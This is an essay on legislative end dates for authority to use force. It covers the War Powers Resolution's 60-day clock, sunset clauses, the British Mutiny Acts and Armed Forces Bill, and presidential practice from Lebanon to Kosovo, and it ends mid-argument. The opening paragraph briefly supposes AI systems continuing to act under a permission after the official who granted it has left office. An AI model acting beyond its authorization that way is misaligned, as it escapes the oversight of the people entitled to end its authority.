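# Time limits on political authority to use force: the War Powers clock, sunset clauses and AI systems

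## Why legislatures put end dates on permission to use force

A time limit on authority to use force ends a permission to fight or spy at a set time unless someone renews it. Legislatures write such limits because permission is easier to give than to take back. The best-known American examples are the War Powers Resolution of 1973, with its 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting, and the expiry dates on several surveillance powers. The authorization against terrorism that Congress passed in 2001 has no end date, and some members have tried for years to add one. AI systems raise a related problem because they could keep acting under a permission after the official who granted it has left office.

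The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces and control spending, and it makes the president commander in chief. It has no procedure for Congress to halt a war, whether Congress permitted it or a president began it alone. Congress last declared war in 1942. Since then, presidents have used force either under an Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF), a statute that permits a war without declaring one, or on authority they claimed for themselves.

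### Four kinds of time limit

A clock on unauthorized action, such as the one in the War Powers Resolution, starts when the executive uses force without permission and runs out after a fixed number of days. Because an event starts the clock, someone has to decide whether that event has happened, usually a lawyer working for the president.

A sunset clause sets a calendar date on which a permission the legislature has given will lapse unless it is renewed. Because the date is fixed, there is much less to argue about. Some sunset clauses come with a grandfather clause, which lets activity begun before the lapse continue after it. For example, the federal Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was to last about five years, but it provided that officials could finish any case already under way when it expired.

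A dated funding cut-off ends the money for using force without repealing the permission. In June 1973 Congress voted to cut off funds for the bombing of Cambodia immediately. President Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. But the government's general funding was about to run out, so Nixon needed a spending bill. He and Congress compromised on a ban on funds for combat anywhere in Indochina after August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

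The last device requires the holder of a power to renew it periodically. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which Congress does not have to approve. This is the weakest of the four devices because the person who must justify the power is the one who wants to keep it. Every year for more than four decades, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

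### The voting arithmetic

Most of the case for end dates rests on how many votes Congress needs to stop a war it has permitted. Suppose Congress permits a war without an end date and later turns against it. To stop the war by law, both chambers must pass a joint resolution, which then goes to the president. (A concurrent resolution skips the president, but lawyers generally hold that it lacks the force of law.) A president who wants to continue the war will veto the joint resolution. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which with full attendance means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives. So either 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the war going, however the other chamber votes.

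In 2019 both chambers passed a joint resolution to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, but President Trump vetoed it. The Senate voted 53 to 45 to override the veto, a majority but well short of the two thirds required.

If the permission expires this year, the president needs majorities in both the House and the Senate to renew it. Opponents in the Senate can filibuster, which means holding the debate open until 60 senators vote to close it, so 41 senators can block renewal. They don't need help from the House, and the president has no bill to veto.

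When 41 to 66 senators oppose a war, the outcome depends on whether the permission had an end date. With the same opinions in Congress, the war continues if there was no end date, and the permission expires if there was one. The war continues under either rule if fewer than 41 senators oppose it and the House supports it. It ends under either rule if at least 67 senators and 290 representatives oppose it.

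Forty-one senators are less certain to block a renewal than 34 are to sustain a veto. The Constitution sets the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto, but the filibuster is a Senate practice that a majority can change. Congress can also create a fast-track procedure that limits debate on renewals, and party leaders can attach a renewal to a budget or defense bill that few members would risk defeating.

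This calculation depends above all on the executive obeying the end date. If the date passes and the forces keep fighting, opponents of the war must pass a new law to stop them. If the president vetoes it, 34 senators are again enough to sustain the veto. The president can also continue without admitting to defying the law, because government lawyers can read the expired statute narrowly, find the authority in an older statute, or rest it on the president's own constitutional power as commander in chief. An end date is most useful when the power cannot work without other people's cooperation and those people will refuse once the law has expired.

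### From the Mutiny Acts to the two-year rule

In 1689 the English Parliament had just replaced James II with William III, and its Bill of Rights declared that keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent was illegal. That spring a regiment at Ipswich mutinied when William ordered it abroad. Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial punish mutiny and desertion with death. The Act ran for about seven months, so William needed Parliament's cooperation to keep that power in force.

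The short term was effective because of the limits of ordinary law. Without a Mutiny Act, officers in England had no power in peacetime to court-martial soldiers on capital charges, and a soldier who struck his colonel had committed only a common assault. A king who wanted a disciplined army had to call Parliament and ask for a new Act, and renewal soon became yearly. Still, the army would not necessarily have dissolved when the Act expired. From 1698 to 1702, mostly years of peace, no Mutiny Act was in force, and a much smaller army carried on without one.

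The framers of the American Constitution knew this history and included a similar time limit, but applied it to army funding instead of military discipline. Congress may raise armies, but it may not appropriate money for them for more than two years at a time, the length of one House term. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy, which could not easily be used against a legislature.

Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in *Federalist* 26, a newspaper essay arguing for ratification. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), the first systematic legal study of laws that expire, finds two arguments in the essay. The first is that the rule makes Congress reconsider at least every two years whether it needs an army, in light of what has changed. The second is that the rule draws public attention to the question, because each time it returns the opposition party has a reason to raise the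 alarm and members must vote "in the face of their constituents". Hamilton added that an army big enough to threaten liberty could only grow by stages, so a plot to build one would have to survive several votes.

Others at the founding saw the veto problem too. James Madison told the Constitutional Convention that legislators would probably limit the duration of doubtful laws "so as to require renewal instead of repeal". In 1789, members of the First Congress argued over whether the new tax on imports should expire. Some thought an end date pointless, since a later Congress could always repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied, as Gersen recounts, that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. Congress included the end date in the law.

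Early legislatures also put end dates on laws about force at home. Gersen notes that every early American riot act except Connecticut's was temporary, and that legislators let them expire after one to three years. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, ran only until March 3, 1801. Whether or not Congress chose the date for this reason, it was the last full day in office for President John Adams, whose administration had enforced the act.

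Executive-branch lawyers have weakened the two-year rule by reading it narrowly. In 1904 the Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, advised that it covered only money to "raise and support" armies in a strict sense, and not the equipment that armies use. In 1948 the Attorney General relied on that opinion to clear aircraft funds that would stay available until spent. As a result, much of the most expensive part of a modern military fell outside the limit without a constitutional amendment.

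### What expiry is meant to do, and whether renewal becomes routine

In principle, Gersen writes, temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules". Either can be the better policy, and a legislature can turn one into the other at any time. The default matters because laws are hard to pass. A bill must get through two chambers and past a president, and most bills fail. The outcome that follows from doing nothing therefore has a large advantage.

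According to Gersen, that advantage shifts power from the executive to the legislature, since the executive must come back and ask for renewal. It also shifts power from the legislators who pass the law to those in office when it expires, because the later majority can end the policy without passing a repeal. A legislature that acts just after an attack knows little about the threat and may be frightened. An expiry date lets it act anyway and sets a time to look again, when there is more evidence and less fear. Gersen thinks this makes temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognized risks, and uses the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 as the test case. He argues that expiry should be the normal practice in suitable fields.

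Expiry dates also have drawbacks, because each one gives interest groups a new occasion to lobby and legislators a new occasion to extract something from them. When Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, James Madison answered that each approaching deadline would bring instability and faction.

The standard objection, though, is that renewal becomes a habit. Hamilton assumed that it would be harder to pass a bad policy in a series of votes than in a single one. Gersen calls this plausible but far from obviously right, for two reasons. A law with an end date may be easier to pass, because doubtful members can vote for it on the ground that it is temporary. The renewal debates may also be less thorough than the original one. If both are true, a series of temporary laws could keep a bad policy in force longer than one permanent law would. Kysar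 (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, goes further and rejects the benefit Gersen values most, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

Oh's *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation* (2015) gives as much weight to whether well-informed people expect a renewal as to whether it happens. An agency that is sure its power will be renewed will hire and plan as if the power were permanent, and by the expiry date it will have a larger operation to defend.

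Since the late 1970s Congress has repeatedly extended a set of temporary tax breaks. But it let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years, and after several renewals it also let the law on independent counsels, the prosecutors who investigated senior officials, expire. Neither expiry is strong evidence that end dates will restrain a president at war, because the weapons ban restricted private buyers and sellers, and the counsel law was a burden on the executive. It is harder for Congress to let a power expire when the executive badly wants to keep it and members fear being blamed for ending it.

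### The British renewal in 2026

Britain has the longest experience with a harder test of that sort. Parliament renewed the law on army discipline every year into the 1950s. Since then, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), it has had to pass a new Act every five years. In the years between, ministers make an annual order to continue the law, and both Houses must approve it. The current statute, the Armed Forces Act 2006, covers all three services. Mills (2026) explains in *Armed Forces Bill 2024-26* that members of the forces have no contract of employment but owe a duty of allegiance to the King, and that without the Act the system of command, discipline and justice would lose its legal basis.

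Mills says the current law expires at the end of 2026, but the defence minister Lord Coaker gave the date as 14 December 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025). The dates probably differ because the scheme has two time limits. The yearly orders run from mid-December, when the last five-year Act became law in 2021, while the outer limit falls at the end of the calendar year. The replacement, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), as introduced, would allow yearly orders up to the end of 2031.

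Ministers introduced the bill on 15 January 2026, and the Commons passed it on 22 June. The Lords amended it and finished their third reading on 27 October. The Commons considered the amendments on 24 November and sent back disagreements, which the Lords considered on 1 December. At that point, less than two weeks before Lord Coaker's date, UK Parliament's list of stages showed no Royal Assent, the step that turns a bill into an Act.

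This deadline has produced a bill mostly about other matters, rather than the national argument about the army that a reader of Hamilton might expect. The minister who opened the Commons debate in January called granting authority for the forces perhaps the most important formal constitutional duty of MPs, but the renewal is one clause out of 55 in the version that reached the Lords. The others deal with such things as housing, reservists, drones near bases and the treatment of victims in military courts. In October the government lost a vote in the Lords by 259 to 173 over the standard of accommodation for single personnel, as Forces News' *Armed Forces Bill* reported. According to the government's own summary, *Armed Forces Bill 2026*, one provision would even end a requirement to report to Parliament on the reserve forces.

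The objection that renewal has become routine is largely right about the British case, but peers did have leverage over military housing because the government needed the bill. More than three centuries after the Ipswich mutiny, the deadline still forces ministers to ask Parliament for renewal, though Parliament mostly gets improvements to the army's terms of service in return.

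## 1973 to 1988: the 60-day clock and its first tests

Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution after finding it could do little about a war it had permitted without an end date. In August 1964, when the navy reported attacks on American destroyers off North Vietnam, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which approved "all necessary measures" against attacks on American forces. President Johnson used it as authority for a full-scale war. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, but American forces fought on in Vietnam for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations*. The Nixon administration held that it no longer needed the resolution because the president, as commander in chief, could protect the troops still in Vietnam.

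The secrecy of the Cambodia bombing added to the grievance. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) recounts, Nixon authorized B-52 strikes on North Vietnamese bases there in March 1969 and insisted on hiding them from the press and all of Congress except a handful of its leaders. The bombers took off for targets in South Vietnam, and ground controllers redirected them across the border in flight. Afterwards Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews, burned every paper with the true locations and filed reports with the false ones. The bombers flew 3,875 such missions in about fourteen months. When a Senate committee asked for the records in March 1973, the Pentagon left out every B-52 strike before May 1970. But Knight had already written to a senator, and on July 16, 1973 the Secretary of Defense acknowledged the bombing. The House passed its war powers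 bill on July 18, and the Senate passed a different one on July 20.

By then Congress had set an end to the bombing through the budget. A funding ban from January 1971 had kept American ground troops out of Cambodia but still allowed bombing, which continued there after the last American troops left Vietnam in March 1973. In *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill*, Nixon (1973) argued that an immediate cut-off would take away the Communists' incentive to negotiate, but conceded that nine government agencies would run out of authority to pay their staff the next day and that benefits to 25 million people were at risk. Four days later he signed the compromise that ended the bombing on August 15. In his *Statement on Signing the Second Supplemental and Continuing Appropriations Bills* (1973), he promised to ask Congress if he needed to do more later in the year. He obeyed the halt, though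 The Summer Daily's *Nixon warns N. Viets* (1973) reported that he was still complaining about it on the last day.

Officials who knowingly violate a congressional spending ban can face criminal penalties, so Nixon would have needed many people to break the law with him to continue the bombing. The Congressional Research Service concluded that funding cut-offs seem to have changed the executive's plans more than other restrictions did. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to stop fighting but does not cut off funding.

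### How the clock works

Section 2(c) of the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) lists three situations in which the president may send forces into hostilities: after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in a national emergency caused by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces.

That reads like a ban on any other use of force, which the Senate had wanted. Deschler's Precedents' *War Powers Act*, part of the House's official record of its practice, describes how the ban disappeared. The Senate bill tied its deadlines to a longer list, which included protecting Americans during an evacuation. The House bill had no list. The negotiators for the two chambers shortened the Senate's list, moved it into a section headed "Purpose and Policy", and explained in their report that the later sections did not depend on it. As a result, 2(c) became little more than a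 statement of what Congress believed the Constitution meant, and the clock in the later sections applies whatever reason the president gives for fighting.

Section 4(a) requires the president to report to Congress in writing within 48 hours in three cases. The first, under 4(a)(1), is when forces enter hostilities or a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The second is when forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country, and the third is when the president substantially enlarges a combat force already there. The president must explain why the forces went, on what legal authority, and how long the involvement is likely to last. Only the first case starts the 60-day clock, and the section does not require the president to say which case a report falls under.

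Section 5(b) gives the president 60 days from the day the 4(a)(1) report arrives or the day it is due, whichever comes first. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) points out that a president who takes the full 48 hours to report therefore reaches the limit on day 62. The table shows the count for fighting that begins on March 1.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
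| 0 | March 1 | Forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent |
| 2 | March 3 | The 48-hour report is due, and the clock starts even if the president files nothing |
| 62 | May 2 | The president must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war, authorized the fighting or extended the period by law |
| 92 | June 1 | The last possible day, if the president has certified in writing that the safety of the troops requires more time to withdraw them |

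If a president reports on the first day, the limit falls earlier, on day 60. Failing to report does not extend the limit, at least under the text of the law. The extra 30 days are only for withdrawing forces safely. The only other exception applies when an armed attack on the United States physically prevents Congress from meeting.

The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues* (2025) explains that the president must end the operation if Congress does nothing. In a war with no end date, a president can keep fighting with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. Section 5(b) requires the president to win a majority in each chamber to continue past the limit, and section 6 sets a timetable for bringing an authorization to a vote before the 60 days run out.

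Section 5(c) was meant to let Congress stop the fighting before the 60-day limit. It requires the president to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities abroad whenever both chambers order it by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto.

During the Vietnam War, presidents claimed that Congress approved the war each time it funded it, and that a defense treaty for Southeast Asia gave them further authority. Congress wrote Section 8(a) to counter these claims. It bars inferring authority to use force from a spending law or any other statute, unless the statute specifically authorizes force and refers to the War Powers Resolution. A treaty counts only if Congress has passed a law implementing it that meets the same conditions.

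Section 8(d) provides that nothing in the resolution is intended to alter the constitutional authority of Congress or the president. It also provides that the resolution gives the president no authority to use force that he did not already have, so the 60-day limit does not authorize 60 days of war. Senator Thomas Eagleton, an early sponsor, feared that presidents would act as if it did, and he voted against the final version.

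Two gaps in the text became important later. First, Congress did not define "hostilities". The House committee chose the word because it seemed broader than "armed conflict", and wanted it to cover confrontations where no one had fired yet but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. That explanation is in the committee's report, not in the law. Second, section 5(b) does not say who decides whether a report was due, so if the president denies that hostilities have begun, Congress and the president can disagree about whether the clock is running.

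### Nixon's veto and the override

Nixon vetoed the resolution on October 24, 1973. He objected on constitutional grounds to the 60-day limit and the concurrent resolution provision, which he said would take away "by a mere legislative act" powers that presidents had exercised for almost 200 years. In his view, only a constitutional amendment could remove those powers. He did not object to the duties to consult and report.

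Nixon's practical objections were better than his constitutional ones. In the *Veto Message to the War Powers Resolution* (1973), he complained that Congress would gain power over policy by doing nothing, when it ought to debate the question and have each member vote yes or no. He also thought an enemy would put off serious negotiations until the 60 days were up, hoping the Americans would have to leave, and that an American commander might escalate to achieve something before time ran out. The worry about enemy delay applies to any public end date for a war. Nixon said the resolution would have hampered American action in four cases, the first three under Democratic presidents: the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a rescue operation in the Congo in 1964 and the Jordan crisis of 1970.

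The majorities in Congress had put their constitutional reply in section 2(b). The Constitution lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and those of every other department or officer of the government, which they took to include the commander in chief. On this view, Congress was regulating how the country goes to war, which it has the power to declare, and did not need an amendment. They could also cite section 8(d)(1) to say they had left the president's true constitutional powers untouched, but that did not settle what those powers are.

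On November 7 the House overrode the veto by 284 votes to 135, four more than it needed, and the Senate followed by 75 to 18. The House had approved the final text in October by 238 to 123, just short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Between the two House votes, Nixon had forced the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Some members who had thought the bill too generous to presidents also voted to override, because they did not want to give Nixon a victory. So the clock became law partly because Nixon was unusually weak that autumn. The White House (1973) said the vote would reduce allies' confidence and might encourage adversaries.

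### What the Justice Department accepted

The first hard questions about the law came in April 1975, when North Vietnamese forces were closing in on Saigon and President Ford wanted to use troops to evacuate Americans and some Vietnamese who had worked with them. The White House gave the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, an hour to answer. Antonin Scalia, later a Supreme Court justice, headed the office at the time.

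Scalia (1975), in *Use of Troops in Vietnam and Cambodia*, reported that section 2(c) "would clearly prevent all of the action contemplated", but he read it as only Congress's interpretation of the Constitution. Section 8(d)(1) left any further constitutional powers of the president intact. He advised that those powers included using troops to evacuate American citizens. He doubted that they covered evacuating only foreigners, although some foreigners could leave along with the Americans.

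The other obstacle was the funding ban, which by 1975 covered the involvement of American forces in "hostilities" anywhere in Indochina. Scalia argued that troops who merely guarded an evacuation would not be involved in hostilities, though he admitted there was room for argument. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, has said there is a good case that the memo "marks the beginning of the end" of the War Powers Resolution. *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, a 2026 article in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, quotes her remark but adds that the memo was only the very beginning. That seems right, since congressional negotiators had already made section 2(c) nearly harmless in 1973. Scalia's narrow reading of "hostilities" was more influential later.

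Two months later, the State and Defense Departments generalized that reading in a letter to a House subcommittee. They defined hostilities as a situation in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing units, and imminent hostilities as a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. Neither term necessarily covered "irregular or infrequent violence". The definition could therefore exclude some shooting, although the House committee had wanted the word to cover even confrontations in which no shots were fired.

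Ford sent Congress four reports that spring. Only one cited section 4(a)(1). He sent it after Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* and he ordered marines to rescue the crew. The operation ended within days, well before the 60-day limit. More than nine years later, that was still the only report to have cited the subsection, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Overview of the War Powers Resolution* (1984). Presidents usually informed Congress "consistent with" the resolution and left the subsection out. In a memo in the Ford Library, one of Ford's advisers saw no point in fighting the duties to consult and notify, but considered section 5's time limit a more serious problem.

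Jimmy Carter's Justice Department stopped contesting the constitutionality of the 60-day limit. In February 1980, while Iran was holding American diplomats hostage and Carter was considering a rescue, John Harmon, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980). He concluded that the president could order a rescue or retaliation without asking Congress, but that the Constitution generally allows Congress to impose the 60-day limit. Harmon could imagine no situation in which the limit, with its possible 30-day extension, would give the president too little flexibility. In practice, the limit required the president to persuade Congress that the fighting had to continue, and Harmon did not think that burden unconstitutional.

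This was a large concession by the executive branch, which the clock was meant to restrain. But the same opinion also made it easier to argue that the clock had never started. Harmon agreed with the 1975 definition, and he doubted that American forces lawfully stationed abroad who came under fire and defended themselves had been "introduced" into hostilities under section 4(a), because introducing them required an active decision. A president who accepted the whole opinion had little reason to challenge the 60-day limit in principle, because he could usually dispute whether or when the clock had started.

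### The concurrent resolution after *INS v. Chadha*

Harmon rejected the concurrent resolution in section 5(c), and in June 1983 the Supreme Court came close to settling the matter in an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had allowed him to remain in the country. The law then let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision on its own, and the House did so. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held that this was unconstitutional. When Congress changes people's legal rights and duties, it must follow the Constitution's procedure for making law: both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the president.

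A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but is not presented to the president, so it meets only the first requirement. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court let stand a lower court's ruling against a two-chamber veto over trade regulations. The Court has never ruled on section 5(c) itself, but the Reagan administration told Congress that *Chadha* had invalidated it, and the House's lawyer called it "presumptively invalid".

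The 60-day limit survived because it does not depend on a later vote. Congress had already made it law in 1973 by the procedure the Court required, with two thirds of each chamber voting to override a veto. The resolution also has a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part.

Congress left section 5(c) in the statute, and members tried to use it against the war with Iran in 2026. In November 1983 Congress added a second procedure, which gives fast-track treatment in the Senate to a joint resolution ordering the removal of forces from unauthorized hostilities. A committee cannot block the resolution and opponents cannot filibuster it, but the president can veto it. The first one to pass the Senate by this route, in December 2018, concerned Yemen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). After *Chadha*, members could force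 a vote on ending a war fairly easily, but Congress could no longer rely on a simple majority to end one. Section 5(b) was now the only part of the statute meant to stop the fighting without the president's consent, and it would work only if someone could establish that the 60-day clock had started.

### Lebanon, 1983

In September 1982, after militiamen massacred Palestinian civilians in two Beirut refugee camps, Reagan sent about 1,200 marines to join an international peacekeeping force. The Lebanese government had said the Americans would not engage in combat but could defend themselves. Reagan informed Congress without saying whether section 4(a)(1) of the War Powers Resolution applied, and for almost a year few people pursued the question.

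On August 29, 1983, shelling killed two marines at Beirut airport. Reagan sent Congress another report the next day, again without naming a subsection. Many members of Congress held that the marines were now plainly in hostilities, which would have put the 60-day limit at the end of October, but the administration would not agree. Its negotiators and congressional leaders compromised on the Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution, which the House passed 270 to 161 and the Senate 54 to 46. Reagan signed it on October 12.

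Congress determined in that law that section 4(a)(1) had become operative on August 29, the day the two marines died, and authorized the mission for 18 months. When Reagan signed it, he reserved his position on the constitutional questions and denied that isolated attacks on American troops necessarily amounted to hostilities, even if they caused casualties.

*The War Powers Resolution*, a Congressional Research Service review of the statute's first 36 years, notes that this was the only time Congress had started the clock by law. *Executive Functions* calls it a rare victory for Congress over war powers. Congress had to make a concession to win it, because fixing the starting date took a statute, which needed either Reagan's signature or two thirds of both chambers. Reagan signed because the statute also authorized the mission for a year and a half, past the presidential election of November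 1984. When a president denies that the clock is running, Congress can start it only on terms the president will accept, unless it has the votes to override a veto.

Neither the clock nor the 18-month limit ended the mission. Eleven days after Reagan signed the law, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the marines' barracks and killed 241 American service members. Support in Congress fell over the winter, and House Democrats prepared a resolution calling for a prompt withdrawal. In early February 1984 the Lebanese army broke up and militias took over West Beirut. Reagan announced on February 7 that the marines would move to ships offshore, and the last of the main force left before the end of the month, with more than 13 months remaining on the authorization.

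The invasion of Grenada, two days after the barracks bombing, is perhaps better evidence that the clock influenced a president. The House voted 403 to 23 to declare that the clock had started, and the Senate approved similar language, but neither measure became law. American combat troops had left by mid-December, within the 60 days. But the serious fighting had lasted only a few days, so Reagan may have had no reason to keep them there anyway.

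### The Tanker War, 1987–88

The administration found a way to avoid such arguments in the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and each was attacking ships that carried the other's trade. Kuwait, which supported Iraq, asked for protection. The United States put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag so that the navy could escort them, and the first convoy sailed on July 22, 1987. Two days later one of the tankers hit a mine.

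Reagan did not send Congress a report about the escorts. His administration held that the navy was not in hostilities and that none were imminent, although that August the Pentagon began giving sailors in the Gulf extra pay for imminent danger. The administration reasoned, much as Harmon had about self-defense, that the ships were on a lawful escort mission and would fire only if threatened.

The fighting began on September 21, 1987, when American helicopters attacked an Iranian vessel laying mines. On October 8 they sank Iranian gunboats, and on October 19 the navy destroyed an Iranian oil platform after a missile hit one of the reflagged tankers. The following April a mine nearly sank an American frigate, and the navy attacked two more platforms and several Iranian warships in its largest surface battle since the Second World War. On July 3, 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook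 an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. American and Iranian forces exchanged fire again later that month.

Reagan reported these incidents one at a time and often added that he regarded the incident as closed, so on the administration's count each clock stopped almost as soon as it started. *Executive Functions* quotes Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who argues that these separate reports on one continuous conflict let the executive "stop and reset the 60-day clock". Counted from the first fight, on September 21, 1987, the 48 hours allowed for a report and the 60 days that follow ended on November 22. The statute's 30-day extension would have allowed unauthorized hostilities until December 22 at the latest. The battle of April 1988 and the shooting down of the airliner both came months after that.

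This is the origin of the intermittent-hostilities argument, which has some support in the text. Section 5(b) requires the president to end the use of force "with respect to which such report was submitted". If each report covers a single exchange of fire, the president has complied once the firing stops, and the next exchange requires a new report and starts a new 60-day clock. According to Anderson, later administrations reasoned this way.

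The text also gives the strongest reason to reject the argument in this case. Section 4(a)(1) covers situations where hostilities are clearly imminent as well as hostilities themselves. Between fights, the navy kept escorting the same tankers through the same waters, against an opponent that had attacked before and was likely to attack again. Only the exchange of fire seems to have ended. The argument would have been much more convincing if the escorts had gone home after October and returned the next spring for some other reason.

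Congress had at least fixed a starting date for the clock in Lebanon, but in the Gulf it left the president to decide when each clock started and stopped. In October 1987 the Senate passed a measure that asked for a report on Gulf policy but did not invoke the War Powers Resolution, and the House did not take up the measure. More than a hundred House members sued to make Reagan file a 4(a)(1) report. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, partly because Congress was divided over what to do.

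Buchwald (2026), in *Lessons of the 1980s*, distinguishes whether the clock starts from whether a president must obey it once it runs out. No one had to answer the second question during the Tanker War. Iran and Iraq accepted a ceasefire in August 1988, about nine months after the 60 days would have ended if counted from the first fight.

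## 1993 to 2023: how presidents and courts treated the clock

Bill Clinton twice kept American forces fighting for more than 60 days, in Somalia in 1993 and over Kosovo in 1999, without the specific authorization that section 5(b) calls for. His administration gave a different legal reason each time, and later presidents reused both. Members of Congress and a few soldiers sued presidents, but no judge has ordered a president to obey the limit.

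### Somalia

President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries from armed gangs, and told Congress he did not intend the troops to become involved in hostilities. By mid-May 1993 the United Nations had taken over the mission and only about 4,000 Americans remained. On June 5 attackers killed 23 Pakistani peacekeepers. Suspicion fell on General Mohamed Farah Aidid, a faction leader, and American forces joined attacks on his compound and weapons.

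Congress had come close to authorizing the mission with an end date. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate passed an authorization in February 1993 and the House amended it in May to run for one year, but the Senate never acted on the House version. Two senior Republicans, Benjamin Gilman and Jesse Helms, asked the administration about the remaining time limit, the 60-day clock, and Assistant Secretary of State Wendy Sherman replied on July 21. She wrote that no earlier administration had thought intermittent military engagements required withdrawal under section 5(b), and that the law was meant for sustained hostilities.

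Sherman's reading went further than Reagan's practice in the Persian Gulf, which at least implied that each clash started a new clock. Under her reading, a campaign of raids against one enemy might never reach the limit if there were gaps between the raids. Gilman said that August 4, 60 days after the attack on the Pakistanis, might be remembered as the day the War Powers Resolution died, because Congress had "decided to look the other way".

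Congress tolerated the Somalia deployment until October 3 and 4, when Somali fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu. On October 7 Clinton met congressional leaders and announced that most of the troops would leave by March 31, 1994. Congress then wrote his date into the annual defense spending law, which cut off money for military operations in Somalia after March 31 unless the president obtained new spending authority. Until then, the law allowed the troops only to protect American personnel and bases and help the UN keep relief supplies moving. Gilman proposed a concurrent resolution to withdraw the troops by January 31. The House changed the date to March 31 and passed the resolution, but the Senate did not act.

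American combat troops left before the deadline. Clinton had picked the date himself, so the cut-off is weak evidence that Congress forced the withdrawal. But it made changing his mind much harder. To keep the troops there into April, he would have needed majorities in both chambers to approve more money, six months after a disaster that most voters had seen on television.

After the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots patrolled "no-fly zones" over Iraq with no binding end date. They sometimes fired at radar and missile sites, and from late 1998 until the 2003 invasion they attacked Iraqi targets often. Presidents did not seek authorization to continue these strikes or report the many incidents under the War Powers Resolution, so there was not even a series of short clocks to dispute.

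Clinton sent about 20,000 troops to Bosnia in December 1995 to enforce a peace agreement. The Senate voted 69 to 30 for a resolution that supported the deployment on the condition that it last about one year, but the two chambers never agreed on a common text, so it did not become law. A year later Clinton committed up to 8,500 troops to a successor force. In March 1998 the House voted 225 to 193 against ordering the troops home.

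### Kosovo

On March 24, 1999, the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Clinton sent Congress a 48-hour report on March 26, so the 60-day limit fell on May 25. The bombing continued until June 10, 78 days after it began. Sherman's argument about intermittent engagements did not apply, because this was sustained combat against a national army.

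Congress voted on the war repeatedly without deciding whether to have it. The Senate had approved air strikes by 58 to 41 the day before they started. On April 28 the House took four votes:

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorizes them | 249 | 180 |
| Order the president to withdraw American forces | 139 | 290 |
| Declare war on Yugoslavia | 2 | 427 |
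| Approve the air campaign, as the Senate had done | 213 | 213 |

Because a tie defeats a measure, the House had refused on the same day both to approve the bombing and to stop it. In early May the Senate voted 78 to 22 to shelve John McCain's proposal to authorize all necessary force.

Meanwhile Clinton had asked for $6 billion to pay for the war and its refugees. Congressional leaders added other military spending and folded the money into a bill for hurricane relief in Central America. The bill passed the House 269 to 158 and the Senate 64 to 36, and Clinton signed it on May 21, four days before the limit.

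The Justice Department treated that law as the missing authorization. It gave the advice in May 1999 and published its reasoning as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000). Section 8(a)(1), the rule on spending laws, stood in the way because the Kosovo law did not refer to the War Powers Resolution. But one Congress cannot take away a later Congress's power to pass laws. The department therefore concluded that section 8(a)(1) could only be a guide to reading unclear statutes, and that it could not override a later Congress that plainly meant to authorize a war by paying for it.

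Justice Department lawyers concluded from the details of the law that Congress intended to authorize continued fighting in Kosovo. Clinton had asked for money to continue the campaign. Congress gave more than $5 billion, referred to the operation by name, and asked for a report on further deployments the Pentagon was planning. It did not restrict the money to protecting troops already in place, which would have suggested the opposite intention. The debates also showed that members knew about the 60-day limit.

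The last point seems to me to cut against the opinion. 

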